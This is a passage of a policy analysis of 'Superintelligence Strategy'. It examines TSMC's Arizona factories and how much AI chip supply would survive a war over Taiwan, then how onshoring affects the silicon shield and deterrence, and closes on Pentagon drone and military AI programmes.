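| Advanced wafers | About a tenth of TSMC's output | About nine-tenths of TSMC's output | Some, mainly Samsung in South Korea |
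| High-bandwidth memory | Very little | Some | Most, in South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | Very little | Almost all | Very little |
| Server assembly | Some, and growing | Some | Much of it, including in Mexico |

An American buyer therefore can't yet rely on the Arizona factory in a war, because there would be nowhere to package the wafers it makes.

### TSMC's Arizona site

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion project and now puts the investment at $265 billion. Only one of the factories there is producing chips.

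| Facility | Process | Position in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 | 4 nm | Running, at about 30,000 wafers a month | Since late 2024 |
| Factory 2 | 3 nm | Building complete, equipment due to arrive from the last quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Factory 3 | 2 nm and A16 (1.6 nm) | Under construction, equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
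| Factory 4 | Not announced separately | Early construction | Possibly by 2030 |
| Factory 5 | Not announced separately | Ground broken on 4 December | No official date |
| Factory 6 | Not announced separately | Planned | Possibly by 2030 |
| Factories 7 to 10 | 2 nm or more advanced | Announced in July 2026 | No official date |
| Packaging plants 1 and 2 | Advanced packaging | Early construction on one, the other planned | Around 2028 or 2029 |

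The nanometre figures are names for generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. The equipment dates come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the production dates for the first three factories come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). According to GeekRadar, a factory can take two years to ship anything after the building is finished, because TSMC has to install the equipment and learn to make usable chips consistently, and each customer then has to test its own designs on the new line.

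TSMC (2022) planned to start 3 nm production in Arizona in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that the company later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner.

Dates for the later factories are less certain. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC aims to have factories three to six producing by 2030, and that the packaging plants may open by 2028. The third factory's schedule suggests that 2030 is optimistic. It broke ground in April 2025, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*, and will receive its equipment 29 months later. At the same pace, the fifth would receive its equipment in May 2029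 and might not produce in volume until 2031.

Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC started work on the packaging plant in April and aims to have advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029. The 2029 target matters more for AI chips than any of the factory dates.

Arizona will also stay behind Taiwan technologically. SETN reports that Taiwanese rules require overseas factories to be at least one generation behind, and that chipmakers prefer to introduce a new process near the laboratory that developed it. By the time Arizona makes 3 nm chips, Taiwan should be making 1.6 nm ones. If America lost Taiwan, it would still have a working factory but would lose most of the engineers who develop the next process.

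### Whether TSMC pledged another $100 billion in December

On 4 December 2026 Trump joined TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, to break ground on the fifth factory. Wei announced an additional $100 billion of investment, and Trump put the new total at $365 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, also counted this as an addition to the existing $265 billion.

It was the same $100 billion that TSMC had announced in July. TSMC's own announcement of the groundbreaking put the total at $265 billion, according to SETN's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026). TSMC then told Reuters that its official investment "remains US$265 billion", but a White House official stood by the higher figure (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026).

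The government's own earlier figures support TSMC's total. A Commerce Department release of 16 July, on the website of its standards agency, NIST, lists an original commitment of $65 billion, $100 billion added in March 2025, and another $100 billion added that day, so the correct total is $265 billion.

The July money is to pay for four more factories. Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in the full plan. But TSMC says on its website that the July expansion also includes packaging plants. If so, the plan would provide better insurance against a war over Taiwan than the state agency's count suggests.

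### Subsidies, tariffs and the other manufacturers

The American government has paid for only a small part of this. TSMC's subsidy under the CHIPS Act was $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the $65 billion plan it supported and 2.5% of the present plan. Announcing the deal in *Statement from President Joe Biden on CHIPS and Science Act Preliminary Agreement*, Biden (2024) said that it put America on track to make 20% of the world's most advanced chips by 2030.

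Customers bear some of the extra cost of making chips in America. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. This hardly matters for AI chips. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 50 AI processors, each costs $400 to make, and a 20% surcharge adds $80 to a product that may sell for $30,000. Chen reports that the first Arizona factory already contributes to TSMC's profits. So money is probably not the main obstacle to making AI chips in America, and larger subsidies would not necessarily open the missing packaging plants much sooner.

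A tariff can close a cost gap too. If a chip costs $400 from Taiwan and $480 from Arizona, a government can pay the Arizona factory $80 a chip or charge importers 20%. The subsidy costs taxpayers money, while the tariff makes data centres more expensive. A tariff also does little good until there are American chips to buy instead. If America taxed chips from Taiwan in 2027, most buyers would pay the tax and keep buying them.

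The trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan reached in January 2026 links relief from chip tariffs to building in America. According to NIST, it also provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States. The second sum could matter more for security if it pays for packaging, materials and components, because TSMC was already building wafer factories there before the deal.

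Intel and Samsung are the main alternatives to TSMC. Intel makes advanced processors in Arizona and has packaging lines in New Mexico, and the American government took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025. But Intel has mostly made its own processors, while the leading AI chip designers have relied on TSMC. Samsung is developing a factory in Taylor, Texas, and Tesla agreed in 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips made there. Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory, so it can carry out more of the stages of making AI chips than any other company.

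Neither Intel nor Samsung could quickly replace Taiwan's production. Engineers design each chip for a particular manufacturer's process, so Nvidia would have to adapt its TSMC designs before Intel or Samsung could make them. Adapting and testing a complex design would probably take more than a year. A company that prepared a second version in peacetime could switch faster, but it would have to pay for a design it might never use.

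### How much of the supply would survive

The production stage with the least capacity limits the supply of finished AI chips. If Arizona can make 10% of the wafers and plants outside Taiwan can package 5% of the chips, a war that shut down Taiwan's plants would leave about 5% of the supply.

The 2027 estimate below adds a small contribution from the second Arizona factory to Jones's figure for the first, and uses the midpoint of his range for Taiwan. The 2030 estimate is based on the assumption that Taiwan's output has grown to 350,000 wafers a month. In the late case, Arizona has two factories making 30,000 wafers a month each and a third making half that. In the punctual case, it has four factories at full output and two at half. TSMC doesn't publish its share of packaging by country, so the packaging figures are guesses based on the opening dates.

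| | 2027 | 2030, if factories open late | 2030, if they open on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month in Arizona | 35,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Advanced wafers a month in Taiwan | 275,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Arizona's share of the two | 11% | 18% | 30% |
| Share of packaging outside Taiwan | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Share of AI chip supply that survives | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Biden's forecast of 20% falls between the two wafer figures for 2030, but packaging would keep the supply of finished AI chips below what those figures suggest.

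In an emergency, the government could order TSMC to stop making phone chips in Arizona and make only AI chips. At 50 large processors per wafer, the first factory's 30,000 wafers a month would yield 18 million processors a year, each roughly equal to an H100. Together they would equal about three-quarters of the computing capacity the world added in the year to late 2026. But the processors would be useless without packaging and memory, so a packaging plant would add more to America's wartime supply than another wafer factory.

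The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out Intel and Samsung, which might add several percentage points by 2030. It also assumes the Arizona operation could run normally without its parent company's engineers, software and spare parts, which is optimistic for at least the first year. If America could package only 2% of the usual supply in 2027, spare wafer capacity would not raise the estimate above 2%.

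America would still have the chips it had already installed, so a lost year of production would be less damaging than these percentages suggest. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year for which Epoch AI has an estimate. If a tenth of installed chips wear out or become too old each year, new chips must equal 170% of the existing stock to produce that growth. With a surviving share *s*, the stock would instead change each year by:

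Annual growth = 1.7 × *s* − 0.1

| | Peacetime | 2027 | 2030, late | 2030, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual change in America's stock of chips | +160% | −1.5% | +16% | +33% |
| Time for the stock to grow tenfold | 2.4 years | Never | 16 years | 8 years |
| Year of the war in which China overtakes America | | Third | Fourth | Fifth |

The last row assumes that America starts with 29 million H100-equivalents and China with 4 million, as they had in late 2026, and that China doubles its stock every year despite the war, which it may not manage. On these assumptions, the paper's claim that losing Taiwan could reverse the American lead is correct, and the Arizona factories would only delay the reversal by a year or two.

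By the formula, a surviving share of about 6% would insure existing services, because it would be enough to replace worn-out chips. America may be close to that by 2027. A larger share would also let the stock of chips keep growing during a war, which matters mainly to a country that wants to keep its lead.

Timing also weakens the insurance. The paper describes a risk over roughly the decade to 2035. If the risk is spread evenly, about half of it falls before 2030, while most of the new factories are not yet running.

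### What onshoring does to deterrence

Making AI chips in America would also reduce China's ability to stop an American bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragile supply of AI hardware among the reasons that sabotage can work. China could exploit that fragility by blockading Taiwan, without touching American territory, but a blockade would be less effective if America had its own chip factories. America would keep its leverage over China, because factories in Arizona do nothing to weaken the export controls on chipmaking machines that restrict China's supply.

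The paper's recommendation that a country secure its supply of chips is in tension with its proposal that both sides leave their data centres exposed, because a secure supply also protects a country against having its AI development stopped. The paper does not discuss whether a rival would object.

How much China would lose depends on the kind of project it wanted to stop. A blockade of Taiwan would be nearly useless against a large training run or an intelligence recursion that uses chips already installed, because either could be under way long before any shortage was felt. It could stop or slow a project that needed far more computing power than America had. If the project needed ten times America's chips, losing Taiwan in 2027 would stop it indefinitely, while losing Taiwan in 2030 would lengthen it from 2.4 years to between 8 and 16.

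Chip production in Arizona would weaken this form of pressure by 2030 but not remove it. An eight-year delay would give any rival enough time to recover. The pressure would end only if America could package most of its chips at home and get enough memory from outside Asia.

Losing the option to blockade Taiwan would not force China to choose a harsher one, because gentler methods would remain. A blockade would itself be extremely harsh. It would cut off chips for phones and cars as well as AI, and could start a war. The paper's ladder of escalation puts threats to assets unrelated to AI at the very top, above strikes on data centres, and a blockade belongs near there.

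Some of those methods might become more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues mention insiders who tamper with chip factories as a form of hidden sabotage. TSMC plans to employ 18,000 people at its 2,000-acre Arizona site, which would give a foreign intelligence service many people to approach. Subtle damage could spoil months of production without killing anyone, and China might be able to deny responsibility. American security services could protect the site better than one in Taiwan, but they would have to vet a very large workforce.

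The concern about harsher methods is more convincing if hidden sabotage fails and China wants to stop American production for years. Instead of isolating Taiwan, it would have to destroy factories in Phoenix, a city of more than a million people, and risk American retaliation against the Chinese mainland. The paper advises building data centres far from cities but does not extend that advice to chip factories. China might be less willing to attack Phoenix, which would make the threat less believable, but the result of an attack would be far worse than a failed training run.

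Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that deterrence does not need a threat to the chip supply, since rivals can still attack the data centre running a dangerous project. This is a good answer as long as that data centre is vulnerable. It becomes weaker if America also makes its data centres more secure, as the AI Action Plan proposes, because China would then be losing both ways of stopping a project.

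America could limit these effects by building only enough domestic packaging to keep hospitals, banks and existing data centres supplied, with some margin for error, and accepting that its AI industry would stop growing during a war. Based on the estimate above, a share of perhaps 10% would be enough. China could then still slow a large new project by cutting off Taiwan, but America would depend on Taiwan for its lead. Advocates of resilience might accept that, but Hendrycks and colleagues probably would not, and companies with customers waiting for more chips would have no interest in a limit.

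Commerce will probably determine whether America builds only enough capacity to recover or enough to grow, and the companies involved don't have to consider whether the additional capacity would make an American project harder for China to stop. AMD (2026) plans to make its newest server processors in Arizona on the 2 nm process and later products on the next-generation A14 process. TSMC attributes its expansion to demand from American customers.

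TSMC and its customers could settle much of the dispute about insurance by reporting how many AI chips they finish each month without any step in Taiwan. Better still, the government could run a practical test by paying Nvidia or AMD to produce a few thousand AI servers with no Taiwanese wafers, packaging, engineers or spare parts, and publish how long it took and which items ran out. If the company finished within a few months in 2028, the estimate for 2030 would look too low. If it was still waiting for packaging after a year, the estimate would look too high.

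The effect on deterrence is harder to test because it depends on what Chinese planners would do if a blockade stopped working. Chinese military writing about American AI would give some indication. If Chinese military writers treat cutting the chip supply as a serious way to stop a bid for superintelligence, and start to discuss attacks on Phoenix as Arizona's output grows, onshoring is pushing China towards more dangerous options. If they focus on hacking and insiders throughout, the factories have probably changed little.

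## Whether moving chip production weakens Taiwan's protection

Hendrycks and colleagues say America should make AI chips at home to prepare for the risk that China invades Taiwan. But many people in Taiwan believe that the world's need for their chips helps to protect them. If they are right, making chips in America could make an invasion more likely by reducing that need.

The name for this protection, the "silicon shield", goes back to *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), a newspaper article by Craig Addison, a technology journalist in Hong Kong. Addison reasoned that an attack on Taiwan's factories would badly hurt IBM, Dell and other American companies, so the United States would very probably step in. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought America had fought mainly over Kuwait's oil.

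The term "silicon shield" now covers two claims, which David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not Trump's AI adviser of the same name) sets out in *Trump's Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan's Growing U.S. Skepticism*. One is that China holds back from attacking Taiwan because its own manufacturers need Taiwanese chips. The other is that America and its allies would defend Taiwan because losing the chips would cause a global depression. Chip factories in Arizona mainly affect America's reason to defend Taiwan, while export controls and China's own chip industry affect China's reason to hold back.

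### China's reason to hold back

Access to Taiwan's AI chips is already a weak reason for China not to attack. New American rules took effect on 19 November 2026, and The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders for 16 nm and newer processes unless the customer has an American licence. Most Chinese designers will have to use 28 nm or 40 nm processes, which are more than a decade old, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Taiwan may add its own restrictions. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that officials were considering much stricter controls in June because Taiwanese law did not treat unauthorised sales of AI chips to China as a crime.

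China still has something to lose if TSMC stops production. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) reports that Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that TSMC makes, to about ten Chinese companies. Each sale gives China a little more reason to keep TSMC running, but it also adds to Chinese computing power, which the strategy is meant to keep behind America's.

Political scientists disagree about whether dependence of this kind prevents war. The traditional view is that trade makes war too expensive. Dale Copeland argues that this holds only while leaders expect the trade to continue, and that a country expecting a cut-off may fight to secure what it needs. America cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and by the following spring Japan had captured the oil fields of what is now Indonesia. By Copeland's theory, the November rules made Taiwan less safe.

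Pham and Scholten think chips differ from oil because no country can capture the whole supply chain. They conclude from their research on trade and conflict that what countries trade matters more than how much, and that goods a country cannot replace deter war best. TSMC's most advanced factories need Dutch machines with German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and an occupying army would get no further supplies of them. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the machines remotely. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, likewise expected that China could not restart production. The evidence from past conflicts is less conclusive than this suggests, because countries that share such supply chains are often allies for other reasons.

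China might attack Taiwan to stop America from using its chip factories, even if China could not use them itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI. If China were losing an AI race that it thought decisive, destroying TSMC's factories there would narrow the gap at once. America's dependence on these factories therefore gives China a reason to attack Taiwan as well as giving America a reason to defend it. In this respect, onshoring makes Taiwan safer, because the factories become a less valuable target.

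### America's reason to fight

Huang Kuo-chang, then chairman of the opposition Taiwan People's Party, said that TSMC's production in America would "hollow out" the island and erode its shield. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States* cites a Global Views Research poll in which a majority of Taiwanese respondents thought that making advanced chips in America weakened the shield. More than 80% attributed TSMC's investment to American pressure, although President Lai Ching-te denied that pressure was the reason.

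American officials have fed this fear by talking about what share of chips America should make. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the two countries each make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her team had "never made any commitment to a 50-50 split on chips". Asia Times links her reply to the belief in Taiwan that the world's reliance on the island's chips helps protect it from attack. Trump said in July 2026 that 40% to 60% of chip manufacturing would be in America before he left office, according to TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026). In December, Lutnick said that America had made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips it used when Trump took office and was heading for 40% and then 50% (China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026)).

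TSMC's plans do not support Trump's figure. When his term ends in January 2029, Arizona will probably make less than a fifth of the company's advanced wafers. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, pointed to the 16 factories TSMC plans in Taiwan and said America would never have as many (ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026)).

Taiwan's government publicly argues that the investment makes the island safer. In a *Foreign Affairs* article in November 2026, the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in America's contest with China over superintelligence. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) quotes his answer to Trump's complaint that Taiwan "stole" the industry: "Taiwan did not weaken America's semiconductor industry." Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* also says that closer ties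 between Taiwanese and American companies could reinforce the shield.

Some opponents of an American war for Taiwan agree that the investment has this effect, and object to it. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's spending in Arizona may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. Onshoring gives American politicians and companies a new partner in Taiwan, but it also reduces what America would lose if Taiwan fell. Which effect is larger depends on whether a president in a crisis would think more about political and business ties in Arizona or about the supply of chips.

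### Keeping the newest processes in Taiwan

Taiwan tries to preserve this protection by keeping its most advanced chip technology at home. In 2025 its legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let officials attach conditions to large investments abroad. According to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*, Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that the change was mainly about TSMC and that the government wanted an "N minus 1" rule, which would keep overseas factories at least one generation behind Taiwan's. The version of the law published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs left the cabinet to decide when the article on overseas investment would take effect. Officials later discussed a stricter gap of two generations, known as N-2 (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*).

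On 8 December 2026, Taiwan People's Party legislator Liu Shu-pin asked for the legal basis of N-2. Science and technology minister Wu Cheng-wen said that TSMC was following it but admitted that nobody had written it down. Cho called it a tacit understanding between government and industry. Liu objected that, without a law or penalties, companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable (yam News' *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026)).

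Even the present gap between Taiwan and Arizona is narrow. Wu explained that each generation's number is roughly 0.7 times the previous one, so the two generations after 3 nm are about 2 nm and 1.4 nm. TSMC plans to start volume production of 3 nm chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027, and Wu expects 1.4 nm production to start in Taiwan in the same half-year. If the 1.4 nm process were a year late, Arizona would be only one full generation behind, and no written rule would stop the factory from opening. When Arizona moves to 2 nm, Taiwan will need a process of about 1 nm to keep the same distance.

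The policy also gives Taiwan less protection in AI than it seems to. TSMC already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona on an older process, so a two-generation gap does not keep AI chip production in Taiwan. These chips depend on Taiwan mostly for packaging, and TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona too. Keeping research in Taiwan probably offers more lasting protection. After reports in September 2026 that TSMC might build a second American site in Texas, Wu said the policy of keeping TSMC's research in Taiwan would never change (SETN's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變* (2026)).

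Taiwan's policy of keeping its engineers and newest processes at home is a problem for the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The better the policy works, the less domestic chip production would protect the United States if Taiwan fell.

### Whether chips were ever the main deterrent

An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth, arguing that America has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, while Taiwan has been a leading chipmaker for two decades at most. American support has been less constant than that. In January 1950 President Truman said he would not defend Taiwan, and he changed his mind only when the Korean War began. But the American navy protected the island in the 1950s, long before Taiwan made chips. Templeman and Mastro, in *Deepening US-Taiwan Cooperation through Semiconductors*, also expect American interests in Taiwan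 to outlast any particular supply chain.

China's leaders also have political aims. They regard Taiwan as part of their country and have put political control ahead of economic cost before, in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and more recently in Hong Kong. A shortage of processors may do little to deter a government willing to risk war with America over sovereignty.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" (Taipei Times, 2022). Liu thought this would deter China. But losing the factories would also weaken America's reason to fight, because American forces could not save the chip supply once an invasion began. Chips therefore give Washington a good reason to threaten war beforehand, but much less reason to carry out the threat. The silicon shield is more credible against a blockade, because the factories might survive and breaking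 the blockade could bring the chips back.

### Surveys, war games and cost estimates

In American polls, chips rank only slightly above other reasons to defend Taiwan. In a Reagan Institute survey reported by the Taipei Times (2025) in June 2025, 71% found Taiwan's role as a chipmaker a compelling reason for military action to defend it, while 70% said the same about protecting other allies and about sending a message to adversaries. Polls also differ on support for sending troops. The institute found in December 2025 that 60% would support committing American forces if China invaded (Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025)). That autumn, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in a China Crisis* (2025) found that the public opposed sending troops.

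Experiments are more informative because researchers can change one fact and compare the answers. *Chips and democracy* (Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao, 2025) reports two survey experiments in America, one during a severe chip shortage and one after supply had recovered, on how far a country's chip industry and form of government affected support for defending it. Advanced chip production raised support significantly during the shortage, but the effect shrank when chips were plentiful. Democracy had a more consistent effect. Support also rose when the country had built advanced chip plants in America, which favours Lin Chia-lung's argument over Huang's. But the experiments surveyed members of the public, and a president facing war would have more to consider.

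Taiwanese opinion of the United States has worsened. Sacks cites a poll in which 60% did not consider the United States trustworthy, 10 points more than in 2024. Wen-Chin Wu, a political economist at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, has surveyed the public repeatedly. *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, from APARC, a Stanford research centre, reports that more than half of his respondents still expected American forces to defend them, but that this confidence fell by about ten points after Trump's election. His respondents were sharply divided over whether TSMC's overseas investment makes Taiwan safer.

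These beliefs can affect deterrence even if they are wrong. Sacks fears that Taiwanese people who expect America to abandon them will see little point in paying for defence and may prefer to negotiate unification while they still have something to bargain with. China could then get much of what it wants without a war.

War games show why America's decision whether to defend Taiwan matters. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of a game simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which it ran 24 times. In most runs America, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion, though America typically lost two aircraft carriers and thousands of troops. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. But the organisers decided in advance whether America would fight, so the game cannot show whether chips would affect that choice.

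Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10% of world output in its first year. China would lose almost 17% of its output and America almost 7%. A blockade would cost about half as much. The estimate includes lost trade and financial shocks as well as missing chips, so chip factories in America would prevent only part of America's loss, and most of China's would remain. This gives supporters of onshoring some reassurance, since China would still have a very large economic reason not to attack.

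### The years in between

Onshoring chip production could be safe once Taiwan can defend itself better, but dangerous before then. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Chinese leaders value taking Taiwan at 75, expect to lose 100 if America fights, and also expect an economic loss.

| | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that America fights | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Economic loss to China | 20 | 12 | 12 |
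| Total expected cost of attacking | 70 | 57 | 57 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Expected gain from attacking | 60 | 60 | 52.5 |

By 2029 onshoring has made America slightly less likely to fight, and export controls and Chinese chip making have reduced what China would lose. Neither change alone would make an attack worthwhile, since the expected cost would still be 65 or 62. Together they bring the expected cost below the expected gain. By 2032 Taiwan has stronger defences, and the expected cost is again higher than the gain. If Chinese planners can foresee those defences, they have a further reason to attack in 2029.

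America's reliance on Taiwanese chips will probably decline slowly. In a war over Taiwan in 2030, America might still lose three-quarters or more of its supply of new AI chips, so its material interest in Taiwan would remain very large. The greater danger is that Beijing believes officials who claim that America will soon make half of its own chips. That would weaken Taiwan's protection years before American factories could produce that many.

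A government following the strategy could therefore start by describing its factories accurately. Sacks wants American officials to say that their interest in Taiwan does not begin or end with chips. Arms deliveries would make this claim more believable, especially if they reached Taiwan before Arizona's later factories opened. The strategy's drone programme could also help if some of the drones went to Taiwan.

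Pham and Scholten recommend spreading production among allies, and they accept a TSMC factory in Arizona as a hedge. They oppose rebuilding the whole supply chain in America, because that would remove much of America's stake in Taiwan. They also want narrower export controls with clear conditions for lifting them, so that China has some reason to remain dependent. Hendrycks and colleagues could easily adopt the proposal to spread production, but narrower export controls conflict with their aim of preserving a Western lead in chips. Pham and Scholten admit that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. If the danger is greatest in the next two or three years, a technological edge now may matter more than keeping China dependent later.

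### A Taiwan crisis under threats of sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction would make a crisis over Taiwan harder to understand. Suppose Chinese ships surrounded the island while an American laboratory was close to starting an intelligence recursion. If Beijing wanted to prevent the recursion, Washington could end the blockade by stopping the work and admitting inspectors. If Beijing wanted Taiwan, stopping the work would not end the blockade, and America would give up an advantage it might need in the war. China would have to make clear which it wanted, and American officials would have to believe it.

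Sabotage would be just as ambiguous. The Pentagon uses commercial AI systems, so a cyberattack that China meant only to halt a training run could look like preparation for an invasion. In quieter times, American officials might wait to learn the attack's purpose, but with Chinese ships at sea they would have less time, and some would argue for striking back at once.

A long war could also provoke the bid for superintelligence that the threats are supposed to prevent. If America lost Taiwan's chips in 2027, China might overtake it in computing power within about three years. American leaders would then be tempted to start an intelligence recursion while they still had more chips, and Chinese planners who foresaw this would have a reason to attack American data centres early in the war. Domestic chip production would make the American lead last longer, so both governments would be under less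 pressure to act quickly. This is a better argument for onshoring than bargaining power. The two governments could also agree in advance not to use Taiwan as leverage in a dispute over AI projects, though China would give up one of its strongest means of pressure.

Researchers could test America's side of the silicon shield by running one war game many times with former officials and changing only the share of AI chips that America makes at home. If the American teams intervened about as often with a share of 40% as with 5%, onshoring would do little harm to Taiwan. If they intervened much less often at 40%, that would support Huang's fear. China's side is harder to test, because teams of foreigners may not reason as Chinese leaders do. Writing by the Chinese military and party would be better evidence, especially if they began to cite American chip factories as a reason to expect Washington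 to stay out.

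## Whether AI weapons and drones steady or strain deterrence

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that armed forces secure a supply of drones, bring AI into command and control (the systems commanders use to follow a battle and give orders), and use AI for hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues want this to start well before superintelligence, because the country that invents a weapon is not always the one that uses it best. Britain fielded the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany built an army around them and used them more effectively in the Second.

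As safeguards, the recommendations call for rival militaries to keep crisis hotlines open and meet regularly, because a swarm of drones near a disputed border could start a fight neither government wanted. Command systems would also require a person to approve severe or escalatory attacks, though not necessarily every smaller engagement. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that anyone who had to approve everything would soon be clicking "accept, accept, accept". They take the idea of a flash war from the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped knock about 9% off a leading American share index within minutes.

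They also distinguish "tame" problems, which have a clear test of success, from "wicked" ones, which don't. They class designing military drones as tame and keeping meaningful human control over AI-assisted command as wicked, which implies that the drones will be easier to build than the main safeguard.

### Drones and Chinese parts

In December 2025 the Pentagon invited companies to compete for orders under its Drone Dominance Program. It planned to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones over about two years for roughly $1 billion, with the price per drone falling from $5,000 in the first round to $2,300 in the last. Ukraine said in 2025 that it could make four million drones a year, so the whole American order would equal less than a month of that capacity.

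American law has barred the military from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras since 2019. Motors and batteries are harder to replace, because China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets and most of its battery cells. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker, which lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. In December 2025 the American regulator that approves radio equipment stopped approving new foreign-made drones and key components, with some exceptions. This protects American manufacturers from Chinese competition at home but does not give them a new source of magnets.

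A larger supply of short-range drones would have little effect on nuclear deterrence. A drone that can sink a landing craft in the Taiwan Strait can't reach a missile silo in western China or Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Drones may also make some crises easier to end. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth well over $100 million. Donald Trump prepared air strikes and then called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that military officers and other security professionals in war games retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

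Governments send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot. If drones tripled the number of aircraft lost in disputed areas and halved the chance that each loss led to fighting, the overall risk of fighting would rise by half. Hotlines would help if officials answered them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

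### What the Pentagon has adopted

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set up seven "pace-setting projects" in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". They include drone swarms, AI agents for managing battles, and a faster way of turning intelligence into weapons, according to the department's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supports the projects, describes one of them, Swarm Forge, as a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.

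Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) explains that project leaders have to show progress every month and that the first demonstrations were due in July. In June, Edwards's *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had begun Agent Network, the project closest to the paper's second recommendation. The project covers battle management, decision support and targeting.

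The Pentagon has adopted AI quickly. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help staff follow a battle and choose targets, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, has reached 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel since December 2025, and about half a million use it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, which also reports that the Pentagon will put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks.

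Most of that use is office work, which hardly affects deterrence but still uses up chips. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, told a conference that AI "is getting put into everything" and that the department lacks the computing capacity for it. The armed forces therefore have their own reason to want the domestic chip supply that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and to call on commercial data centres in an emergency.

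Oversight has grown much more slowly. By February 2026, the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, also found "significant reductions" in the civilian staff who oversee weapons testing, and doubted that the office could do its job if the shortage continued.

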